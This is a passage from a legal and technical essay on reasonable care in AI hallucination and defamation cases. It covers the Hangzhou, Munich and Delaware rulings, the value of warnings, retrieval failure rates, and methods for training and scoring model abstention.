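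CTILS specifies the required effort more exactly. Reliability has to reach the market average, and the requirement is higher for services in health care, psychological counselling and emotional companionship. The court thought that current technology could not review every answer from a general chatbot, which gets unpredictable questions on every subject. White had said much the same in Georgia. The argument is weaker for a product like the housing website's chatbot, whose answers depend on a few statutes that a program can search.

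Accounts of the judgment, which was still unpublished in February 2026, also differ on which technical measures the court credited. CTILS lists the company's national security filings and "multiple-layer guardrails" but doesn't mention retrieval. Song and Wu report that the court cited retrieval both as an example of a common industry measure and as a reason for finding the company not at fault. Their account is better evidence because it appeared in the *People's Court Daily*, the court system's own newspaper, and a presiding judge of the Hangzhou court contributed a commentary. If Song and Wu are right, retrieval is the only one of the four technical safeguards that any of these rulings credited by name.

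But the court seems to have considered whether the company used retrieval, not how well it worked. The correct information was on the college's website, and a system that had fetched the right page and answered from it would not have continued to defend the false claim that the campus existed. Either retrieval failed on this question or the model did not use what was retrieved, and a court assessing effectiveness would have asked which of these happened.

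The market average is also a more forgiving standard than Judge Hand's. The tugs' owner in *The T.J. Hooper* would probably have met it, because so few carriers supplied radios. But the Hangzhou rule moves with the market. Once most providers use retrieval, a provider that leaves it out falls below the average, and the plaintiff does not have to argue that a whole industry has lagged. Xiao Wan, the judge who wrote that commentary, similarly defends fault liability by arguing that it lets the standard of care evolve with the technology. A standard based on the market average, however, can evolve only as fast as typical companies do.

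As in Georgia, the plaintiff would have lost anyway. He said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts, but he offered no proof, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected his decisions. CTILS calls it an open question what a provider would owe a vulnerable user who suffered real harm.

### Munich: an order that did not depend on fault

For certain searches, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, falsely connected two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. One began with "Yes" and said the company was known for dubious business practices. The system had apparently confused the publishers with other companies that were disreputable. None of the linked pages made the connection, so these were content failures. The publishers sent Google a formal demand to stop, and Google did not respond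 adequately.

On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich I issued a temporary injunction (case 26 O 869/26) forbidding Google to repeat most of the claims. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had been more lenient with operators of ordinary search engines, reasoning that they only help people find what others have written and that a duty to check it all in advance would threaten how search works. The Munich judges thought this reasoning did not apply to a system that evaluates several websites and writes something new. They also noted that the victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made the accusations.

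The court did not have to decide whether Google was careless, because German law requires proof of fault for damages but not for an injunction against an unlawful infringement of a person's rights. It was enough that the false statements were Google's, that they harmed the publishers unlawfully, and that Google might repeat them. The texts had already disappeared, but nothing stopped the system from generating them again, and Google had not signed the usual undertaking to pay a penalty if it did. A company with every available safeguard could receive the same order. Its safeguards would matter if it later broke the order, because German courts fine a company for a breach only if the company was at least negligent.

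The judges did make one remark relevant to reasonable care, that Google alone could check the summaries, "at least by comparing the underlying third-party websites with its own statements". That is claim verification, roughly what White had called infeasible in Georgia, but AI Overviews already have sources to check against, whereas the ChatGPT version that Riehl used had none. The court did not examine what the comparison would cost or how many errors it would catch, so a plaintiff in a negligence case would still need to prove both.

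Such a check would probably find many unsupported claims. The Decoder cites an analysis by the AI startup Oumi for the *New York Times*, in which AI Overviews running on Gemini 3 answered 91% of questions correctly. For 56% of those correct answers, the linked sources did not support what the summary claimed. A strict check would therefore also flag many true statements.

In June 2026 Google said it was reviewing the decision, which was not yet final. A temporary injunction is also a quick procedure, and the publishers supported their case with sworn statements rather than at a full trial.

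### Delaware: complaints that went unanswered

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 for $15 million, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations that he sexually assaulted several women, abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says the tools also invented sources. Google has not claimed that any of the statements are true.

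The case is important for reasonable care because of what Starbuck says he told Google beforehand. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist. He tagged the company and its chief executive and asked for a correction. A Google employee contacted him that day. He complained publicly again in February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received written notices from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements.

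In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual claims as true and asks only whether he could possibly win. Both sides agreed for the purposes of the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice. Adams thought he might be able to, because the notices might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, who might have done nothing although they could have acted. She had not seen the notices and did not know what they contained.

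Adams also let in a much stranger argument. Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike, and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Claims Journal (2026) quotes Adams's remark that it would be premature to rule out an AI that understands its own programming, "sensational as that theory may be". *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary on the case, also discusses the theory. The theory seems unlikely to survive discovery, when the parties must exchange evidence, because a language model can invent a confession just as it can invent a conviction, and Google's own records will be far better evidence of how many people saw the statements.

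The allegation about the notices does not depend on anything the chatbot said about itself. Musser and colleagues had described almost this situation in their brief for the Georgia court. After an Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted of bribery, OpenAI began filtering out the claim. Musser and colleagues argued that a court should find actual malice when a false statement recurs after a company received credible notice of it, could have filtered it out and did nothing. Walters could not have used this argument for the original output because he did not notify OpenAI before he sued.

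For a private person, who usually needs to prove only negligence, an ignored complaint would be even stronger evidence. The company can then foresee the harm with certainty, and prevention costs less because the company no longer has to look for the error. But a complaint about one error may not help prevent others. Starbuck's 22 statements contain many different accusations, and a filter for one would let the rest through. PPC Land reports that Google has said his claims mostly concern Bard hallucinations it dealt with in 2023. If so, Google will have to explain why all the statements he is suing over date from 2025.

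The decision is weak evidence of who will win. Walters's claim also survived a motion to dismiss, in January 2024, but failed sixteen months later once the court had evidence. Starbuck will have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, and his lawyer acknowledged in court that finding and questioning the people who saw the statements would be a problem.

### Whether a warning can replace a safeguard

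In all four cases the company argued that it had warned users or that users already knew AI makes mistakes. The Georgia and Hangzhou courts counted warnings in the company's favour. In Delaware, Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers at this stage because nothing before her showed their wording or who had seen them. In Munich, Google argued that people know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that being able to disprove a statement does not usually excuse whoever made it, and that the summaries would be of little use if everyone regarded them as unreliable.

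Neither court that gave weight to warnings treated them as sufficient proof of care. Cason also relied on OpenAI's technical efforts, and the Hangzhou court made accuracy measures a separate duty. Warnings helped OpenAI more on the question of whether the output was defamatory. Goldman points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim on that question, future suits of this kind will fail. But Cason's finding on that question also rested on Riehl having seen ChatGPT produce "flat-out fictional" answers before, and on ChatGPT having told him in the same conversation that it could not open the link.

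Riehl's experience also illustrates how a warning works on an actual reader. OpenAI quotes his testimony that he "knew something was off". Walters quotes him from the same deposition calling the output "very convincing" and saying he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". Both can be true. Riehl, an experienced user who had read the warnings, half believed the story and then checked it. He could check it because he had the real complaint and could telephone the foundation's head, but most people who ask a chatbot about a stranger have no such document or contact.

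Research on trust gives some reason to expect ordinary users to be less cautious. Musser and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Cabiddu and colleagues, which suggests that people trust a technology more as they depend on it in more situations. They also quote OpenAI's warning in its GPT-4 documentation that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models. According to The Decoder, studies show that people almost never click on the sources in AI Overviews. None of this evidence measures how many people act differently after reading that a chatbot makes mistakes. A company that wants credit for its warning should have to produce that number, as it would for any other safeguard.

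Even a fairly effective warning would seldom make a good check unnecessary. In the housing website's basic case, expected harm was 30 cents per answer, and a citation check costing 5 cents prevented half of it. Suppose a free warning saves one in five of the tenants who would otherwise have lost money, which lowers expected harm to 24 cents. If the check still prevents half of the remaining harm, it saves 12 cents and costs 5, so reasonable care still requires it. The check would stop being worthwhile only if the warning alone prevented more than two thirds of the harm.

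Under American product law too, as Ayres and Balkin noted, a warning does not excuse careless design. In defamation, the person harmed is also not the person who reads the warning, so Walters, Starbuck and the Munich publishers could not protect themselves by being sceptical. Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who first says she doesn't know whether the story is true. The comparison is a little unfair, because a chatbot doesn't choose its story as a gossip does, but the disclaimer does mainly protect the speaker.

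A company can also weaken its warning through advertising. Musser and colleagues note that OpenAI promoted GPT-4 for its "greater accuracy" while arguing in court that no reasonable user would take ChatGPT's output about Walters as fact. The most useful warning Riehl received was ChatGPT's response that it could not read the document, but a later response undid that warning by stating that it could.

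Warnings are most useful when they are specific and address errors that remain after a company has taken other reasonable precautions. The Hangzhou court seems to have had this in mind when it asked providers for prompt, explicit warnings where users have a lot at stake. A note beside the citation saying that the system could not find any study by Hallam and Reyes would have helped the tenant much more than a general notice under the text box, but the system would have had to look for the study first.

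## Answering from retrieved sources

A chatbot may retrieve documents from the open web, through a search engine, or from a collection the deployer has chosen, such as the housing website's copy of the Rental Code. The Hangzhou court credited retrieval without examining how well it worked. That is a serious gap, because a system can fail at any of six steps between the question and the citation, and after most of these failures the user still sees an answer with a link beside it.

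### From the question to the citation

**Deciding to search.** In most products, the model decides whether a question needs a search. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites tests by Kale in which four models used their built-in search on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that needed it. (This Walters is a computer scientist, not the radio host who sued OpenAI.) The models answered the rest, between one in sixteen and one in eight, from memory. The usual sign of this is an answer with no links. A deployer can prevent it by making the system search before every factual answer, but users then also wait for unnecessary searches.

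**Forming the query.** In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. The model ran one search, restricted to PayPal's website and built around Chriss's name. It got 18 results, opened none, and confirmed the claim with a link to an outdated article on the site. The query probably contributed to the error, since a search for a name together with a job title favours pages that pair the two. Similarly, if a tenant asks how "the ban on repainting deductions" works, the model's search could find only pages that assume there is a ban.

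**Ranking.** The order of search results largely determines what kind of source the answer rests on. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 real questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten models with search from five companies. Of the 761,495 citations they could evaluate, 29.2% were to blogs and social media, 21.1% to company websites, 17.5% to official institutions and 8.8% to research. Overall, 27.1% of citations were to a type of source the researchers considered unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. For most models, this rate nearly doubled on high-stakes subjects such as health and money.

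These ratings are based on the type of source, so an accurate blog post by a housing lawyer could still count as a failure. But the pattern is useful to a court because models from the same company cited similar mixes of sources. Seo and colleagues attribute most of the variation in citation quality to the companies' search systems rather than to the models. The housing website could avoid much of the problem by searching only the Rental Code and a few official guides.

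A model can answer from the snippets in its search results, each a line or two of text from a page, or it can open the page. To measure the difference, Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, in areas including drug labels, company finances and sports transfers. For nearly all of these facts, seven model configurations received the same ten search results, which always included a page with the current answer. gpt-oss-120b opened no page in 2.6% of its searches, while the small model qwen3-8b opened none in 76.0%. Answers written from snippets alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. On sports questions, the figures for the open-weight models were 20.2% and 2.1%.

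Weaker models' tendency to skip more pages may explain part of this gap, as qwen3-8b was also the least accurate. A second experiment is better evidence. On about 50 sports claims, gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right Wikipedia page among the results, and never when the researchers put that page directly into the prompt. The number fell from 11 to 1 for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 16 to 8 for qwen3-8b.

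How much a model reads also depends on its search tools. GPT-5.6 Luna relied on snippets in 53.6% of searches with OpenAI's search tool, but in 9.9% with the researchers' tools. The extra reading did not make it more accurate on plain questions (93.5% with OpenAI's tool, 91.8% with the researchers'), but the share of answers contradicted by a citation fell from 2.6% to 1.0%.

Even a model that has retrieved the right pages can combine them wrongly when it writes its answer, as Google's system apparently did in the Munich case when it confused two publishers with other companies. Such errors are hard to spot because each part of the sentence may be true of some person or company.

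A model can also answer from memory when the retrieved page contradicts it. Walters and colleagues gave three models a prompt that named a footballer's old club, followed by his current Wikipedia page, and then asked where he played. They tracked how strongly each club's name figured at successive layers, the stages of computation that produce an answer. When qwen3-8b answered wrongly, the new club led for several layers before the old one overtook it near the end. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b, while in gemma-4-31b the old club led throughout. The page therefore usually affected the computation even when the final answer was wrong. In a separate test, repeating the full question after each page the model opened, a very easy fix, corrected 41 of 157 failures, or about a quarter. A chatbot trained before the city amended its Rental Code could therefore give the old rule even after retrieving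 the new text.

**Citing.** Finally, the system attaches sources to its sentences. Seo and colleagues found that 30.6% of citations misrepresented the page they pointed to, usually because the page didn't support the claim at all. The rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. Companies that did well on this measure often did badly at choosing sources. GPT-5 cited an unsuitable type of source only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented the page in 42.3% of its citations, while Claude Haiku cited unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time. A small language model graded the citations and agreed well with human graders on samples of 200, but the researchers could download only 58% of the cited pages, so these percentages are approximate.

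Eight models with search fabricated 4.8% of the links they gave, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report, fabricated 10.7%. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 links per question and fabricated 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's gave 41 and fabricated 3.5%, so long reports don't have to contain as many fake links as Google's did.

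*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports tests in which agents became less factually accurate as they searched more, while measures such as whether the links opened and stayed on topic barely changed. A company that tests only whether its links work would miss this decline.

### What search changed on hard questions

The HalluHard test by Fan and colleagues, published in February 2026, compares the same models with and without web search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medical guidelines and 200 in coding. The law questions include 200 from Magesh and colleagues' 2025 study of commercial legal research tools. The research questions come from the abstracts of scientific papers, and the medical ones from published clinical guidelines. After each answer, another language model generates a natural follow-up question in the role of the user, until the conversation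 has three turns.

In every field except coding, the prompt tells the model to cite a source for each factual claim. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 of the questions in each of these fields and sampled five claims per answer, for up to 1,500 claims per field. An automatic judge looked up each source and checked whether it supported the claim. In coding, the researchers used all 200 questions, and a response failed if it relied on software packages, installation commands or functions that don't exist. The first three rows below show the percentage of claims that were unsupported, and the coding row shows the percentage of responses that failed.

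| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT, but most of the improvement came in research and medicine. In law, Opus improved by about 12 percentage points, and GPT did slightly worse. Opus also did slightly worse in coding. With samples of this size, differences of two or three points could easily be chance, so these two declines are best read as no measurable difference. The law results are the relevant ones for the tenant, and even with search, about a third of the claims there had no support.

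Search was much better at preventing fake sources than at getting the models to use real ones correctly. On research questions, reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT. Content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT.

These figures overlap, since a claim with a fake source also has no support. Subtracting the reference failures from the totals in the table leaves the claims that cited a real source which did not support them, an error that is harder to catch than a fake source. With search, these errors fell from 45.4% to 22.6% of all claims for Opus, but only from 47.2% to 46.2% for GPT. Among claims that cited a real source, the unsupported share fell for both models, from about 74% to 24% for Opus and from about 66% to 49% for GPT. GPT's errors stayed about as common overall because many more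 of its claims cited a real source.

Fan and colleagues suggest this happened because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages, which a model can read easily. If this explanation is right, GPT was choosing better sources but writing about them without having opened them. A deployer could fix some of this by converting its documents to plain text in advance. This would be worth doing for a city code, which might well exist only as a PDF.

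Searching once at the start of a conversation may not be enough. In the three fields with citations, error rates rose in later turns, apparently because models built on their own earlier mistakes. Among seven models without search, about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later.

HalluHard is meant to be hard, and search works much better on easy questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with search got 95.1% on SimpleQA, which leaves little room for improvement. Newer models have replaced both models in the table, so a plaintiff suing over a current product should not rely on Opus 4.5's numbers. The failures continue, however, as the PayPal example from August 2026 shows.

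### What happened in a product people use

Benchmarks test models under conditions that researchers choose, but the start-up Oumi tested a finished product with built-in retrieval, Google's AI Overviews, for the *New York Times*. Oumi ran SimpleQA questions through Google Search and captured the summaries and the passages they linked to (Webb, 2026, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). One language model judged whether each summary was correct, and another judged whether the linked passages supported every claim in it.

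About 91% of the 1,609 summaries generated with Gemini 3 were correct, but 57% of those correct summaries contained at least one unsupported claim. Only 39% of all the summaries were both correct and fully supported. A third of the 4,876 individual claims had no support.

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 56% of correct answers could not be verified with Gemini 3, up from 37% with Gemini 2. In Webb's account, those figures are shares of all answers, and they come from only 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both versions. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 60% and 42%. Gemini 3's correct answers were therefore harder to verify, although it answered more of the same questions correctly (94%, up from 89%).

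These numbers probably overstate the lack of support, because Oumi compared each summary only with the passages that Google's links highlighted, and Gemini may have used text elsewhere on the same page. Oumi also excluded searches whose citations didn't link to such passages. It sells tools for building AI models and used its own claim-checking model as the judge, though a manual check of 25 accurate summaries found few mistakes. Google said the study had "serious holes" and objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. The errors seem minor, since by Webb's account Gemini models score within about three percentage points on Google's own corrected version of the test. The second objection is stronger, because people seldom search for trivia and the test doesn't show how AI Overviews would do on a question about rent deposits.

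An unsupported claim can still be true, so the results also don't mean that half of all AI Overviews are dangerous. But without support, users lose the ability to catch the roughly 9% of summaries that are wrong. Those summaries are not easy to recognise from their citations, since the linked passages supported about half of their claims. A summary can accurately repeat a source that is wrong or about something else.

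### Whether reasonable care requires it

Good independent evidence, including HalluHard, shows that retrieval reduces errors. Walters and colleagues found that search raised models' accuracy in checking claims about recent changes by 27 to 42 percentage points. Training could not have supplied these facts, because they changed after it ended. The case for requiring retrieval is therefore strongest for products that answer questions about prices, office-holders, drug labels or current law, and much weaker for a chatbot that helps people write poems.

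The effect of retrieval is less certain for the housing website. The earlier example assumed that retrieval would cut losses from one answer in 1,000 to one in 5,000. Neither model's law results on HalluHard support such a large reduction, but those models were searching the entire web. The website could put the relevant section of the Rental Code in the prompt, which is closer to the experiment where gemma-4-31b's 14 errors disappeared. Statutes are harder to read than the first line of a footballer's biography, so the website would still have to test this approach on its own questions.

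Searching costs very little. Fan and colleagues paid about 11 cents for the web searches needed to check roughly 120 claims, or about a tenth of a cent per claim. Processing every page the model opens adds more cost and delay. If the total is 2 cents per answer for the housing website, and retrieval reduces tenants' losses by about a quarter, roughly in line with Opus's improvement in law, then retrieval would prevent nearly 8 of the original 30 cents of expected harm per answer. Reasonable care would therefore require it. Retrieval would cover its cost by preventing only about 7% of the harm. If it had no effect, as GPT's law results suggest is possible, reasonable care would not require it at any price.

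Retrieval can also do harm by making the remaining errors more convincing. A careful person would look for the name of PayPal's chief executive on PayPal's website, so a wrong answer that cites the site may be easy to believe. If retrieval makes a quarter fewer answers wrong, but people are a third more likely to act on a wrong answer that has a citation, the number of injuries stays the same. Those fractions are invented, and the studies described here measured errors rather than what readers did about them. Still, a company should not assume that harm falls in proportion to errors. Walters and colleagues also mention the risk that someone could plant misleading text where a search engine will show it in a snippet and a model will repeat it without opening the page.

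A small deployer can now add retrieval without retraining a model. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in HalluHard used search through the companies' ordinary developer services. Walters and colleagues connected open-weight models, which anyone can download, to results from a commercial search service. Not every product offered retrieval in 2023, when Frederick Riehl used a version of ChatGPT with no internet connection, and a court would have to judge that version by what was practicable then.

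Search is also customary among the large companies. Seo and colleagues tested models with search from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. Checking the citations does not appear to be customary, since a company that checked them effectively would hardly let 30% or 40% of them misrepresent their sources.

A company that offers answers about changing or specialised facts without any retrieval is therefore careless in most cases, unless it can show that retrieval would not have helped with its users' questions. But having retrieval should not be enough to show reasonable care. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had radios on board, but the radios did not work. Similarly, a search tool is of little use if it returns 18 results and the model opens none of them.

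A working system should search whenever the answer depends on facts that may have changed, use suitable sources, and be able to open their file formats. The deployer should also compare a sample of its answers with the pages they cite. None of this requires new technology, and the system's logs will usually record whether the model searched and what it opened. Such a log could be the best evidence in the tenant's case. If it shows that the chatbot never opened Section 14, she can name a specific, inexpensive precaution that the website left out, although she would still have to show that reading the section would have changed the answer.

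The case for also checking citations before the user sees them depends on how many errors a check would catch. When Walters and colleagues asked for a source with the answer, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers pointed to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current ones. A perfect comparison of answer and page would have flagged most of the outdated answers and almost none of the others. Real checkers make mistakes, though, and these questions had short answers that a program can compare easily. Where answers are this easy to compare and the stakes are more than trivial, a deployer that already has the page should have a good reason for not making the comparison.

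## Training models to say they do not know

Search does not always find an answer. The housing website's copy of the Rental Code may contain nothing about repainting, and the model must then decline or guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring favours guessing here too, because a model scores nothing for reporting that its search failed. The same choice arose in the Georgia case, when Riehl gave ChatGPT a link it could not open.

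### When a guess pays

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. On an ordinary test, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday is worth making. Kalai and colleagues propose charging for mistakes. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. Answering then earns, on average:

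p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining if this is more than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. A model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

At a threshold of 0.5, a mistake costs 1 point. A model that is 60% likely to be right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, and the same model can expect 0.6 − 3.6 = −3 points, so it should decline. (For a threshold of 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, which looks like a slip. The formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

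Several of India's national entrance exams penalise wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and state this in their instructions. Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to do the same for models by stating with every question how confident a model should be before answering. Without a stated threshold, no model can be best for everyone, because the right amount of caution depends on an unknown penalty. They also want these penalties in the mainstream tests that developers already compete on, since another specialised hallucination test would be easy to ignore.

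Ideally the penalty for a mistake would match the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general test, because the harm varies with the application and its users, but a deployer can estimate it for its own product. In the housing website's basic case, expected harm was 30 cents per answer. If 15% of answers are wrong, each wrong answer does $2 of harm on average, while a right one is worth $1. Under Hand's test, applied to a single answer, the penalty for a mistake should therefore be twice the reward for a right answer, and the chatbot should answer only when it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. If the average loss were $30,000 instead of $300, each wrong answer would do $200 of harm and the threshold would be 99.5%.

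### How developers train abstention

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argued that a model that predicts text well will produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Any caution therefore has to come from later training. In a talk on the newer paper by Kalai and colleagues, a co-author said that this later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. That weakens the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, on which Lidsky and Daves rely. However, a model could also reach zero by declining to answer every difficult question.

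The simplest method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of chosen examples. The developer asks the model thousands of questions with known answers, several times each, and records how often it answers correctly. The training example for each question then contains the correct answer if the model was reliably right, and some version of "I don't know" if it wasn't. Supplying the missing facts instead can backfire. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them. The developer also has to repeat the testing for every new model, because a larger successor will correctly answer some of the questions that its predecessor had to decline.

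In reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the model gets a question right three times in ten, and the grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing averages 0.3 and abstaining 0, so training gradually eliminates the abstentions. A three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Guessing now averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model learns to abstain. A harsher penalty can also teach the model to withhold answers that are usually correct. If a wrong answer scores −9, answering a question that the model gets right eight times in ten averages 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the model learns to abstain on that question too.

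A developer can also reward calibrated confidence. The model gives an answer together with a probability that it is right, and it is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it marks as 70% likely are correct. One suitable penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 60% of the time, its average penalty is 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.40 if it states 100%, so it does better by stating its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which Kalai and colleagues cite, explores rewards of this kind.

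Calibrated confidence suits the division of labour between developer and deployer better than a fixed tendency to refuse, because the developer trains the model once and each deployer picks its own cut-off, perhaps two thirds for questions about rent deposits and 99.5% for drug doses. This works only if the model's stated confidence is reliable on the deployer's questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models' stated confidence performed poorly or did not carry over to new subjects, though it also cites evidence that fine-tuning helps.

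Kirichenko and colleagues measured how ordinary training affects abstention, using Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example conversations, and then on pairs of better and worse answers, improved both accuracy and abstention in most situations. The last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks with checkable results, reduced abstention. This is expected when only right answers earn a reward, because abstaining never earns one.

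The improvement from training on preferred answers is more surprising. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) predicts that such training will encourage fabrication, because raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. The Tülu result deserves more weight than a general prediction because it is a measurement, but it comes from one family of models, and the effect probably depends on who rates the answers and what they are told to reward.

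None of the Tülu stages was designed to teach abstention, so these results don't show how much a dedicated method would achieve in a commercial model. Because leading developers rarely publish their training recipes, a plaintiff has to argue mostly from how the finished models behave.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, the test behind the wrong-guess rate, measures what a model remembers about fields such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis now runs it with 3,000 questions. Its net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions, which is the Kalai rule with a threshold of 0.5. When *AA-Omniscience* appeared in November 2025, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones.

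The table shows wrong-guess rates from autumn 2026. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Wrong-guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Opus, Argon and Carbon at high effort come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, also reports the rise from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a much lower figure for Carbon without naming an effort setting. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard lists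 4% for Carbon at medium effort, so the 11% and 4.2% figures probably describe the same model at different settings.

A gap of almost fifteen to one between competing products is good evidence that a capable model can guess much less than GPT-6.2 Astra does. Argon is certainly capable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), it equalled OpenAI's best model of the time on the firm's overall index in September, partly because it hallucinated less. (On the harder version of the index that followed in October, it was seven points behind.)

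Comparing models from the same company is even more informative, because rivals differ in many ways besides caution. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy, which suggests that much of the earlier guessing was avoidable. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a similar improvement at Google earlier in the year, a drop of 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% comes from a revised set of questions, so it does not show that OpenAI's models have since become worse.

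A plaintiff could cite these numbers much as the barge owners' side could cite the tugs that had working radios. But an expert would still have to explain how Google achieved its low rates and whether another developer could have done the same by a given date. Dates also matter for deployers. By Huxiu's account, Google opened Argon to paying users only in mid-October 2026 and initially offered Carbon only to selected organisations. A company sued over an answer from that spring could not have used either model. The lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was then 17%, for Grok 4.20, down from a little over 25% in November 2025, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

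### What a low rate can hide

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest wrong-guess rate on the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. A model can get a rate this low by declining most questions. For example, if it gets 4 of 100 questions right and 1 wrong, and declines the other 95, it has guessed wrongly on 1 of the 96 questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 1%.

Claude Fable 5.2 is near the opposite extreme. It gets 79% of the questions right, the most of any model, and about 12% wrong, which gives it the highest net score, 67. The wrong answers make up more than half of the 21% that it does not answer correctly, so its wrong-guess rate is about 57%, nearly as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's. The imaginary model is far safer by this measure, but hardly anyone would want to use it.

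Learning more can raise a model's wrong-guess rate, as the ten-question example showed, and can even lower its overall score. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall index and avoidance of wrong guesses a weight of 5%. Suppose a model gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 105 wrong, and declines 105. It then learns 50 of the facts it used to decline, and nothing else changes. Its accuracy rises from 79% to 84%, but its wrong-guess rate rises from 50% to 66%, and the two measures' combined contribution to its index score falls from 10.4 points to 10.1. Rewarding abstention at all is still an improvement on the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised, but a court should not adopt a maximum wrong-guess rate as its standard of care.

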